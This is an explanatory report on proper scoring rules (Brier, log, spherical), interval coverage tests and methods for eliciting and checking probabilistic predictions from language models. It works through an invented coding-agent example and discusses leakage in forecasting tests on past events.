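# Proper scoring rules and interval coverage tests for evaluating probabilistic predictions from AI systems

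## What a probabilistic prediction claims and how it can be checked

A probabilistic prediction gives the probability of an event, or a range in which a quantity will probably fall. Weather services publish such predictions for rain, and central banks publish them for inflation. Language models can produce them too. Before starting a programming task, a model can give its work a 90% chance of passing, or estimate with 90% confidence that the task will take between 20 and 60 minutes. Anyone who plans around these numbers has a reason to check how reliable they are.

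Statisticians use two main tools to check probabilistic predictions. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a prediction once the outcome is known, so lower scores are better. The rule is "proper" if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their true beliefs. A coverage test compares the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecaster's stated intervals with the share that the forecaster claimed.

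### Origins in weather forecasting

Much of the method comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) described a controversy over how to grade weather forecasts that had already lasted more than half a century. A forecaster who knew the grading formula could often improve his grade by "hedging" or "playing the system", which meant forecasting something other than what he expected. Brier proposed letting forecasters state probabilities and grading them by the squared difference between each probability and the outcome. He noted that a forecaster gains nothing by stating only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

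*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the general idea of scoring rules that reward honest probability reports back at least to Good in 1952. McCarthy first stated this property clearly in 1956, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). The word "proper" apparently dates to Winkler and Murphy in 1968, according to Gneiting and Raftery. The US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974).

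### The forms a prediction can take

The same forecaster can express uncertainty about one programming task in several ways.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| A single probability | The work has a 90% chance of passing. |
| Probabilities over several options | All tests pass: 60%. Some pass: 30%. None pass: 10%. |
| An interval at a nominal level | The task will take 20 to 60 minutes, with 90% confidence. |
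| Quantiles | The time has a 5% chance of being under 20 minutes, a 50% chance of being under 35 and a 95% chance of being under 60. |
| A full distribution | A curve gives the chance of finishing within any number of minutes. |

For an event that either happens or does not, a single probability completely describes the forecaster's uncertainty. With several options, the probabilities must add up to 1, and the options must cover every possibility without overlap. Uncertainty about a quantity such as a temperature or a duration is harder to describe. Murphy and Winkler point out that infinitely many intervals could express the same belief about tomorrow's high temperature, and that each describes only part of it. A complete description needs the whole distribution, which takes a forecaster longer to work out and is awkward to report, so an interval is a compromise between completeness and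 convenience.

An interval also needs a nominal level, which is the share of outcomes that the forecaster claims such intervals contain. If a forecaster announces only that the high will be between 70 and 76 °F, his audience cannot tell how confident he is. Murphy and Winkler observe that he may be almost certain of that range in settled weather but give it no more than an even chance in changeable weather. Different intervals can have the same level, so forecasters often use central intervals, which leave the same probability outside at each end. A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a stated probability, so a central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

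### An example, and why one outcome settles little

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code on its own, works through 12 sessions. Each session is one continuous run of the model with 5 tasks. Before starting any of the 5, the agent states for each task the chance that its work will pass and a 90% interval for the minutes needed. It gives every task a 90% chance of passing. Of the 60 tasks, 42 (70%) pass, and 48 of the 60 intervals (80%) contain the actual time.

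If an agent gives a task a 90% chance of success and the task fails, the failure does not prove the prediction wrong, because a true 90% chance still means failure one time in ten. A single outcome can contradict a prediction only if the prediction was 0% or 100%. More generally, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) notes that the true distribution behind an outcome remains hypothetical in practice, and an evaluator has only the forecasts and their outcomes.

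A single result is weak evidence for one forecast over another, but many results together can be strong evidence. Suppose a rival forecaster gives each of the 60 tasks a 70% chance of passing. A failure is three times as probable on the rival's figure (30%) as on the agent's (10%), while a pass is about 1.3 times as probable on the agent's figure (90%) as on the rival's. Over the whole record of 42 passes and 18 failures, the ratio is (0.7/0.9)⁴² × 3¹⁸, so the record is about 10,000 times as probable on the rival's figure.

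That calculation treats the 60 results as independent, but they may not be. If one misread instruction causes all five tasks in a session to fail, those five failures provide little more evidence than one would, and the factor of 10,000 is too large.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The agent in the example is badly calibrated on its record, since it stated 90% every time and only 70% of its work passed.

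The corresponding idea for intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their stated intervals. Observed coverage is that share in the sample. The agent's intervals have a nominal level of 90%, but their observed coverage is 80%. There are 12 misses, or outcomes outside their intervals, while a 90% level implies about 6.

An early check of this kind took place at the Denver office of the National Weather Service between August 1972 and March 1973. Two experienced forecasters stated central 50% and 75% intervals for high and low temperatures. Murphy and Winkler found that, over 132 forecasts, the 50% intervals contained 45.5% of the temperatures and the 75% intervals contained 73.5%. Two other forecasters stated probabilities for intervals of a fixed width, 5 or 9 degrees, and their probabilities were on average considerably too high. This suggests that the way forecasters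 are asked affects their calibration, but the evidence is weak because different people used the two formats and there were only two in each group.

Neither calibration nor coverage shows whether the predictions were informative. If the agent had given every task a 70% chance of passing, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used its predictions to decide which tasks needed a second look. Suppose instead that it had given 40 tasks a 95% chance and the other 20 a 20% chance, and that 38 of the first group and 4 of the second had passed. The number of passes would still be 42 and the calibration would still be perfect, but these predictions would separate the tasks likely to pass from those likely to fail.

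The constant 70% is a base-rate forecast, which gives every case the overall frequency of the event. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. Brier scored ten real forecasts from a period when it rained 3 times out of 10. Stating a 30% chance of rain every time would have given a loss of 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which varied, had a loss of 0.19. His original formula counts rain and no rain separately, so these values are twice what today's version gives. He also warned that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are, because that also depends on how often they are close to 0 or 1.

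A forecaster can achieve the right interval coverage without giving any information about the quantity being predicted. For example, a forecaster aiming for 90% coverage could give nine unbounded intervals and one empty one. Only the empty interval misses the outcome, so coverage is exactly 90%.

These forecasts lack sharpness, which means how narrow the intervals are or how concentrated the stated distributions are. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecasting method sharp if its intervals are on average shorter than those of a naive method. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so an evaluator can measure it before any outcomes are known. For the same reason, sharpness alone is not evidence of skill. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tasks can make every interval one second wide or state 100% for everything.

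Gneiting and colleagues showed by simulation that two forecasters can pass the same calibration check even when one makes more precise predictions. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that number, also with variance 1. One forecaster knew the first number each time and stated the correct distribution. The other ignored it and always stated the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. For both, outcomes fell below each stated quantile about as often as they should, so the standard check did not distinguish them. But the first forecaster's central 90% interval is 3.29 units wide, while the second's is 4.65.

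Another forecaster in the same simulation, modelled on an example that Hamill published in 2001, never stated the correct distribution. In each round it picked one of three faulty distributions at random: one centred half a unit too high, one centred half a unit too low, and one with a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. The faults almost cancelled, so in the long run the share of outcomes below any stated quantile differs from the correct share by at most about a third of a percentage point. A set of predictions can therefore be calibrated overall even when it contains errors in opposite directions. For example, if a coding agent's 90% intervals contain the true value for every short task but for only 80% of long ones, its coverage over equal numbers of each is exactly 90%.

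The aim that Gneiting and colleagues propose is to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

### Two questions for an evaluator

An evaluator can use a proper score to measure how good a set of predictions was, because the loss depends on both calibration and sharpness. To compare two forecasters, the usual procedure, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe, is to average each one's losses over the same cases and prefer the one with the lower average. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of cases mix the forecaster's skill with the predictability of the outcomes. For example, an agent that receives only routine tasks can get a low loss with little skill at assessing its own abilities.

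An evaluator may instead want to test a specific claim, such as that these intervals contain 90% of outcomes. A coverage test does this without needing a second forecaster for comparison. In the example, the test must determine whether an agent whose intervals contain 90% of outcomes in the long run could plausibly get only 48 hits out of 60 through bad luck.

Coverage tests and proper scores can give conflicting results. The second forecaster in the simulation would pass any coverage test but do worse than the first on a proper score. Narrow intervals that contain 88% of outcomes may earn a lower loss than very wide ones that contain 90%, even though a large enough sample would show that the narrow intervals fall short of their claimed 90% coverage. Someone choosing between two agents needs the score, while someone setting deadlines by the upper ends of an agent's intervals needs to know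 whether the stated level holds.

### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

The agent's intervals for minutes are prediction intervals, which means each is a range for one outcome that has yet to occur. They are easy to confuse with confidence intervals, which also come with a percentage but are ranges for a fixed, unknown quantity, usually an average, estimated from a sample.

A formula in NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a page of software documentation from the US standards institute, brings out the relation between them. Given *n* past observations with mean x̄ and standard deviation *s*, the interval for the mean of *m* new observations is

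x̄ ± *t* · *s* · √(1/*n* + 1/*m*),

where *t* is a multiplier that depends on the level and on *n*. For a single new observation, *m* is 1 and the root is √(1 + 1/*n*). As *m* grows without limit, the mean of the new observations settles at the true average, the term 1/*m* vanishes, and what remains is the confidence interval for that average. The standards body ASTM notes that the prediction interval for one future observation is always the wider of the two, because a single observation varies more around its prediction than the sample mean varies around the true one.

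In practice, a confidence interval for an average is much narrower than a prediction interval for a single case. Suppose that 60 earlier tasks took 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes and a roughly normal spread. The 90% confidence interval for the average runs from about 36 to 44 minutes, and the 90% prediction interval for the next task runs from about 6 to 74. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards a single value, but the prediction interval would stay almost as wide because individual task times would still vary. An evaluator who mistook the confidence interval for a prediction about single tasks would find only about 17% of task times inside it and would wrongly conclude that its author was far too confident.

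Evaluating the agent involves both kinds of interval. The 60 ranges it gave in minutes are prediction intervals, and the evaluator checks each against one measured time. The 80% coverage is the share of these intervals that contained the measured time. Another 60 tasks would probably give a somewhat different figure, so the evaluator puts a confidence interval around the 80% to show how precisely the sample estimates the agent's long-run coverage.

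## Collecting probabilities and intervals from a language model

An evaluator can check the agent's predictions only if each one will have a single, unambiguous outcome. "The work will pass" is ambiguous because the tests could be the ones in the repository or a hidden set, and the agent could have one attempt or several. Before the run, the evaluator writes down the event, the rule for deciding whether it happened (the resolution rule) and the deadline. For example, the work passes if the first submission passes every hidden test within three hours of the start, and fails otherwise. The evaluator also needs to define the number of minutes being predicted. If the run ends at three hours, an unfinished task has no completion time, so the evaluator could define the quantity as the time to submission or 180 minutes, whichever comes first.

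### What "confidence" means

A model's "confidence" can mean its probability of being right or the strength of its evidence, and only a probability can be calibrated. The forum thread *GlassBallAI* (2026) reports on a dataset of stock forecasts by Google's Gemini models, in which only about 28% of forecasts with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 got the direction of the price right. A commenter noticed that the prompt seemed to tie confidence to the amount of evidence. The dataset's developer agreed and added a separate field for the probability of being correct. The low hit rate did not show that the models' probabilities were wrong, because a forecast can rest on plenty of evidence and still have only about an even chance of being right.

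The commenter also tried to reproduce the 28% from public closing prices and got about 55.5% over 1,756 forecasts. The published data did not show which reference price was used or whether a case was one forecast or one session, so the two figures may measure different things.

A prompt can prevent the confusion by defining the scale. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), and defines each as a range for the probability that the answer is correct.

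### Asking for a number

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model to write one, often in the same reply as its answer. This works with any model that follows the instruction. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes two variants. In the first, the model lists its two best candidate answers with a probability for each. In the second, it assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across several candidates, including "None of the above" for the remainder. A model that writes a single number may consider only its top answer, while a full list makes it divide the probability among the candidates.

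The probabilities that language models state tend to be coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had the open model Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight distinct confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. This leaves a user few thresholds to choose from. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% required the next threshold, which discarded 39.7%.

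The prompt should also make clear whose answer the model is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares prompts that attribute the same multiple-choice answer to the model or to the user. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, summarize earlier work as finding that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own.

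### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can use them without asking for a number. For a yes-or-no question, the evaluator takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and rescales them to sum to 1:

*p* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

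The same method works for multiple choice if each option has a one-token label, such as A or B. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes a version that ends the prompt with a fixed phrase, such as "Final answer:", so that the next token is the label.

Probabilities are harder to obtain for answers longer than one token. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product, 0.36, is the probability of that exact wording. The model may have assigned additional probability to other wordings of the same answer. The product also shrinks as answers get longer, so Kim and Kang use the geometric mean, here about 0.71. The geometric mean does not shrink with length, but it is not the probability of any event.

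Token probabilities also depend on the preceding text. Kim and Kang measured each answer's token score after two different prompts, using five open models and four question sets. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer and asked for a confidence. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one also rose, from 57% to 76%. For stated confidence, that chance was 70%, so an evaluator would prefer stated confidence if the token scores came from the bare question, and token scores if they came from the original prompt. The better method changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only clear reversals.

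### Sampling many answers

An evaluator can also ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of replies that give a particular answer as the probability of that answer. For a numerical question, the quantiles of the sampled numbers give an interval. The model must sample with some randomness, and for free text the evaluator needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same.

Agreement measures a model's consistency, not its accuracy. A model that has learned a false date may give it every time. The method also suits the coding agent poorly, because sampling its work would mean doing each task several times, when the purpose was to get a prediction before starting. The evaluator could instead sample the agent's stated predictions and average them.

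Estimating quantiles precisely takes many samples. Even with 100, only two or three fall below the 2.5% quantile. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) drew 100 numbers for each series they asked a model to continue, and the model took several steps to generate each number. To avoid drawing so many samples for each new series, they trained a small network to predict the quantiles from the model's internal activations in a single pass. This method requires access to the model's weights and sampled answers to train the network.

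### Costs, access and comparisons

The table gives the costs that Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated for Qwen3-32B on classification tasks, as multiples of the cost of an answer with no confidence estimate.

| Method | Relative cost | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 1.7 | Text | Few distinct values |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 2.3 | Text | Few distinct values |
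| Token probability of the label | 1.0 | Token probabilities | Depends on the preceding text |
| Agreement among four answers | 4.0 | Text, random sampling | At most four distinct values |
| Average of four stated numbers | 6.8 | Text, random sampling | Cost |

Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities. Anthropic offers an interface for software written for OpenAI's models, but its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, says that the interface ignores requests for token probabilities. The interface allows one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. On Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects any temperature below 1, so an evaluator cannot lower this setting to make the sampling less random. The documentation of AI SDK, a software library for calling models from several companies, lists neither temperature nor token probabilities as available for GPT-6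 and later models. For such models, an evaluator can only ask the model to state its probabilities or intervals, or sample repeatedly at the default temperature.

No method has been the most accurate in every comparison. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg tested small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). On the 842 questions for which every method gave a value, agreement among 10 answers had a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.171 for stated confidence after recalibration. Only 28% of the answers were right, so a constant forecast of 28% would have scored 0.202. But in the classification tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, agreement among four answers was the worst method in the table at separating right from wrong labels, and asking for two guesses was the best. The two studies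 used different tasks, models and numbers of samples.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) found in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* that neither stated nor token-based confidence was clearly better for forecasts of future events. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters and judged them against the forecasts of a human crowd rather than the outcomes. None of these results shows which method would work best for a current frontier model. An evaluator can use a pilot on separate questions to choose one method, then fix it before the main test.

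### Asking for an interval

A request for a "range" does not specify the interval's nominal level. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) prompts for a point estimate and the two ends of a 95% interval. *QuantSightBench* (2026) also evaluates intervals that models state directly.

The prompt should also ask for equal tails, so that a 90% interval leaves a 5% chance on each side. Suppose the agent gives 0 to 60 minutes as its 90% interval for a task. A time cannot be below zero, so the whole 10% lies above 60 minutes. Someone who assumes equal tails and books an hour for the task will run over twice as often as they expect.

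"Point estimate" is ambiguous too, because a model's mean, its median and the number it writes when it always picks the most probable token can all differ. Task times, for example, often have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median. An evaluator who wants the median should ask the model for a value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below.

Asking for quantiles settles all of this. The agent could state the numbers of minutes, counted from the start of the task to submission, that it has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. The 5% and 95% quantiles then form a 90% interval, the 25% and 75% quantiles form a 50% interval, and the 50% quantile is the median. Piskorz and colleagues use these five quantiles plus 2.5% and 97.5%, which also gives a 95% interval.

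### Checks that need no outcomes

Some errors can be found before the outcomes are known, because the model's answers contradict one another. Quantiles must not decrease as their probabilities rise, so an equal-tailed 95% interval must contain the equal-tailed 90% interval. Probabilities over several options must sum to 1. If the agent's 95% quantile is 60 minutes, its answer to a separate question about the chance of taking longer than 60 minutes should be 5%. The questions should be asked in separate conversations, since a model that can see its earlier answer can adjust the new one to match.

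In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran such checks on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. They asked for the probability that a label was correct and, separately, for the probability that it was not. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum of the two differed from 1 by 0.293 on average when the researchers used token probabilities and by 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities. With token probabilities, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the average difference was 0.064. But when the researchers asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average.

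Random variation between replies can cause some of these differences even if a model has no systematic fault. Li and colleagues therefore asked Jev every question twice and used the gap between the replies to estimate how large the differences would be from random variation alone. The actual differences were about five times as large.

A model's stated confidence should not change much with the way it is asked for. Ghosh and colleagues asked small models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, all below the minimum of 0.60 that Ghosh and colleagues had set. In the choice format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. With a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points on average, so answering is better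 than passing when *p* is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

These checks can expose faults but cannot establish that a forecast is good. A model that gave one third to each of three labels on every item would pass all the arithmetic checks but give the user no information. Li and colleagues point out that a very confident model also looks more coherent than it is, because probabilities near 0 and 1 leave little room for error in the sum.

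The evaluator should also decide in advance how to handle contradictory answers. Dividing probabilities by their sum or sorting quantiles is reasonable if the same rule applies to every model and the evaluator reports how often it was necessary.

### Repeated samples

When an evaluator samples a model several times, the score depends on whether the forecast is one draw, the median or mean of the draws, or every draw separately. Suppose three draws give a task a 60%, 90% and 90% chance of passing, and the task fails. The squared errors of the draws are 0.36, 0.81 and 0.81, which average 0.66, while the mean forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.64. If the task passes, the draws average 0.06 and the mean forecast gets 0.04. In both cases the difference of 0.02 is the variance of the draws, so under the Brier score a mean forecast never does worse than its draws do on average.

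A score for the mean or median of several draws evaluates a procedure that queries the model several times. Someone who asks the model once needs the score for a single draw. The evaluator can estimate that score more precisely by scoring every draw and averaging the losses within each question, but ten draws on one question are correlated and do not count as ten independent tests. An evaluator who chooses between these scores after seeing the outcomes can pick whichever looks best.

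### Refusals and unreadable answers

Researchers often drop replies that contain no usable forecast. For example, Kim and Kang drop replies that their software cannot read, which removes up to about 10% in one combination of model and question set. This is harmless only if the missing forecasts resemble the others. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, most invalid replies were requests for clarification. A model may sensibly ask for clarification when it is unsure, in which case dropping these replies removes mainly hard questions.

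Suppose the coding agent had returned no readable forecast for 10 of its 60 tasks, and 8 of those 10 had failed. Of the other 50, 40 passed. The agent would then appear to pass 80% of the tasks to which it gave a 90% chance, although it passed only 70% of all its tasks.

Dropping questions can also distort a comparison between methods, because each method may lose different ones. When Ghosh and colleagues pooled all available answers, stated confidence and agreement among samples had similar calibration errors, 0.036 and 0.043. On the 842 questions that had both measures, the errors were 0.037 and 0.070.

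A better rule is to fix the number of retries and substitute a default forecast if they all fail. For an event, the default can be 50%, which has a Brier loss of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who reports its true probability *p* expects a loss of *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25, so it can't lower its expected loss by refusing a hard question. For a forecast in minutes, the default can be a wide interval based on earlier tasks.

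A default interval gives no information about the agent's own coverage, so for a coverage test the evaluator should report how many intervals are missing and how much they could change the measured coverage. If 43 of 50 readable intervals contain the outcome and 10 more are missing, coverage is 86% among the readable ones. Over all 60, it would be between 72% and 88%, depending on how many of the missing intervals would have contained the outcome.

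### Leakage in tests on past events

The coding agent states its predictions before it begins, so nobody yet knows the outcomes. Forecasts of elections or wars may take months or years to resolve, so researchers often use past events instead. They give the model only information from before a chosen date and ask it what happened next. This works only if the model has no other access to the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways a model can get that access.

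The way questions are selected for a test can give away their answers. Suppose a test held in 2025 includes a question, first asked in 2021, about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only if the war happens. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for someone who knew when they had resolved. Paleka and colleagues propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the date of the test.

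Questions written from news reports after the event have a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers reached more than 80% accuracy on the dataset's yes-or-no questions by exploiting such patterns.

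Date-filtered searches can return pages written or updated after the chosen date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions, fetching roughly 100 pages for each question. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had changed since publication, and others had wrong dates or sidebar links to newer articles. Omissions could also reveal the answer, as when a timeline that ran to 2025 showed no war between the US and Iran. The percentages are approximate because a language model graded the pages, and its grades exactly matched those of human graders on only 76% of a sample.

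El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect of leakage on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. A model's average Brier loss was 0.108 with strongly leaking pages and 0.242 with leak-free pages, barely better than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. Deleting the leaking pages does not fully solve the problem, because search engines also use later information to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a filter for pages from before 2020, the results were about US politics, though the phrase only gained that association in January 2021. El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards on retrieval, or tests that use stored, dated copies of the web.

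The outcome may also be in the model's training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date as guidance for users, but do not guarantee it. A version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Biden and Xi on 15 November. They could not confirm that this came from training data later than October, because the press had discussed the visit that month and the model might have guessed the date. The model's release date is a safer cutoff, provided that the developer has not since added newer facts to its system prompt.

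Yuan and colleagues did not know their models' training cutoffs, so they used only questions posted after October 2023 and stated a date for "today" in each prompt. Models released in 2025 may still have learned about events from 2024, and telling a model to ignore later events does not remove that knowledge. This affects the study's main measure less, because it is the change in a forecast after a news item, and prior knowledge affects the forecasts both before and after.

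### What to record

A complete record lets someone else recompute the results and shows which predictions belong together. The agent's probability of passing a task and its interval for the time in minutes answer separate questions about the same task, so they share an event identifier. Question identifiers stay the same across models and repeated draws, so readers can compare forecasters on identical cases. The table shows the record for one of the agent's intervals.

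| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Session identifier | Session 7 |
| Event identifier | Session 7, task 3 |
| Question identifier | Session 7, task 3, minutes |
| Resolution rule and deadline | Minutes from start to first submission, or 180 if there is none by then |
| Form of the forecast | 90% interval with equal tails, in minutes |
| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature, reasoning setting, available tools |
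| Prompt | Full text and version number |
| Time of the forecast | Date, time and time zone, before the task begins |
| Information available | Files, search queries and pages retrieved |
| Draw and attempt | Draw 1 of 1, second attempt after one unreadable reply |
| Raw replies | Full text of both attempts |
| Forecast used | 20 to 60, with no repair or default |
| Outcome | 74 minutes, from the session's log |

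## Scoring probabilities of events

Write *p* for the stated probability of an event, *q* for the forecaster's true belief, and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a scoring rule gives the loss *L*(*p*, *y*), a forecaster who believes *q* but reports *p* has an expected loss of

*q* · *L*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *L*(*p*, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every belief, reporting *p* = *q* minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly proper if that is always the only report that does. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, another report may have the same expected loss as the honest one.

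### Why the Brier score is strictly proper

The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², so the expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term *q*(1 − *q*) does not depend on the report, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* = *q*. Any other report raises the expected loss by the square of its distance from the belief. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, while reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25.

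This holds only in expectation. On a single task that passes, a forecaster who said 100% scores better than one who said 70%, even if 70% was the better estimate.

### Absolute error and accuracy

The absolute error |*p* − *y*| is improper. If a forecaster believes the event has probability *q*, the expected loss from reporting *p* is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*. For a belief of 0.7, this equals 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1. Reporting 1 gives an expected loss of 0.30, while the honest report of 0.7 gives 0.42. Ranking models by the average probability they gave to the correct answer has the same problem, because that average is 1 minus the mean absolute error.

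Accuracy counts a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects the same 30% chance of being wrong from any report above 50%, and so has no reason to prefer reporting 70% to 51% or 99%. This makes accuracy proper but not strictly proper. Paleka and colleagues note that several studies of language models as forecasters report accuracy, and they recommend it only as a sanity check on yes-or-no questions.

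### The log and spherical scores

Two other strictly proper scores are common in the literature. The log score is minus the logarithm of *r*, the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The spherical score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to psychology in the 1960s, divides *r* by the length of the vector of all the forecast probabilities. The table uses natural logarithms and subtracts the spherical score from 1 to make it a loss. Its three middle columns give average losses on the coding agent's 60 tasks, of which 42 passed.

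| Score | Loss | Always 90% (the agent) | Always 70% | Always 50% | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − *r*)² | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Log | −ln *r* | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.69 | Infinite |
| Spherical | 1 − *r*/√(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 1 |

A constant forecast of 70% has the lowest loss of the three under every score because it matches the share of tasks that passed. The ranking of the other two depends on the score. Compared with a constant 50% forecast, the agent ties on the Brier score, does worse on the log score and does better on the spherical score. More data would not settle this, since Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many outcomes.

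The difference between two forecasters' total log losses also shows how strongly the evidence favours one over the other. The agent's average log loss is 0.154 higher than that of a rival who always says 70%, which adds up to 9.2 over 60 tasks. Raising *e* to the power 9.2 gives the earlier factor of about 10,000 in the rival's favour.

### Proper scores and convex functions

For every proper score for events, an honest forecaster's expected loss *H*(*q*) is a concave function of their belief *q*. For the Brier score, *H*(*q*) = *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If the report is fixed at *p* while the belief *q* varies, the expected loss is a straight line in *q*. This line meets *H* at *q* = *p*, where the report is honest, and propriety means that it never goes below *H*. The line is therefore a tangent to *H*, and *H* is concave because it never rises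 above its tangents.

The argument also works in reverse. Starting from any smooth concave function *H*, the tangents define a proper score:

*L*(*p*, 1) = *H*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*H*′(*p*), and *L*(*p*, 0) = *H*(*p*) − *p* *H*′(*p*).

With *H*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), these formulas give (1 − *p*)² and *p*², which is the Brier score again. The score is strictly proper if no part of the graph of *H* is straight. For accuracy, the graph is two straight lines that meet at 50%, so all reports on the same side of 50% get the same score. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards rather than penalties, which flips the sign of *H*, so their theorem links proper scores to convex functions.

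### Which probabilities matter most

Proper scores differ in how much weight they give to errors in different parts of the probability range. To see what this means, suppose a user accepts the agent's work without review when the work's chance of passing is above some threshold *c*, and otherwise reviews it. Accepting failed work incurs a loss of *c*, and reviewing good work incurs a loss of 1 − *c*. With these losses, a user who knows the true chance minimizes expected loss by accepting exactly when it exceeds *c*.

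If *c* is 0.8, accepting failed work causes four times the loss of an unnecessary review. A user who believes the agent's 90% forecast accepts all 60 tasks and loses 0.8 on each of the 18 failures, for a total loss of 14.4. A user who is given a 70% forecast reviews everything and loses 0.2 on each of the 42 passes, for a total loss of 8.4. If *c* were 0.5, both users would accept everything and have the same loss.

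Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, a proper score adds up these costs over all thresholds, with a weight *w*(*c*) on each:

*L*(*p*, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − *c*) *w*(*c*) d*c*, and *L*(*p*, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ *c* *w*(*c*) d*c*.

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. The forecasts of 90% and 70% lead to different decisions only when the threshold *c* is between 0.7 and 0.9, where the average extra loss per task is *c* − 0.7. Multiplying this loss by 2 and integrating over *c* from 0.7 to 0.9 gives 0.04, which is the difference between the two forecasts' Brier scores, 0.25 and 0.21.

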